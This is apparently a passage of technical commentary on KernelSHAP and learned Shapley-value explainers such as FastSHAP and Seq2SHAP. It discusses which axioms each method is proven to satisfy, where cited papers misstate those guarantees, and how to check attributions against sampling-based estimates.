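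KernelSHAP satisfies efficiency in every run, but the original version is proven to satisfy symmetry and the dummy property only in the limit, as the number of samples grows. Covert and Lee's unbiased version satisfies them in expectation. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues attribute KernelSHAP's non-zero results to measurement noise because it "satisfies the axioms in expectation", which understates the guarantee for efficiency and overstates what has been proven about the original version for the other two properties.

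Sarpong and Commey's survey also lists KernelSHAP and exact Shapley values as equivalent "in expectation". *FastSHAP* more carefully calls KernelSHAP "consistent and empirically unbiased". With 1,500 coalitions and about 25 players, any bias is probably negligible compared with the random error. A proof that the axioms hold on average would still not limit the errors in this table, because they come from one KernelSHAP estimate per example.

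Speed and a correct total are poor reasons to trust a learned explainer on a new kind of input. A better check is to run permutation sampling or KernelSHAP on a few dozen such inputs and compare the individual attributions, allowing for their standard errors. Comparing only summary scores can hide large errors in individual attributions. Seq2SHAP's summary score had a correlation of 0.99 with the reference on both data sets tested, but KernelSHAP with only 200 coalitions came slightly closer, taking 3.3 seconds per example.
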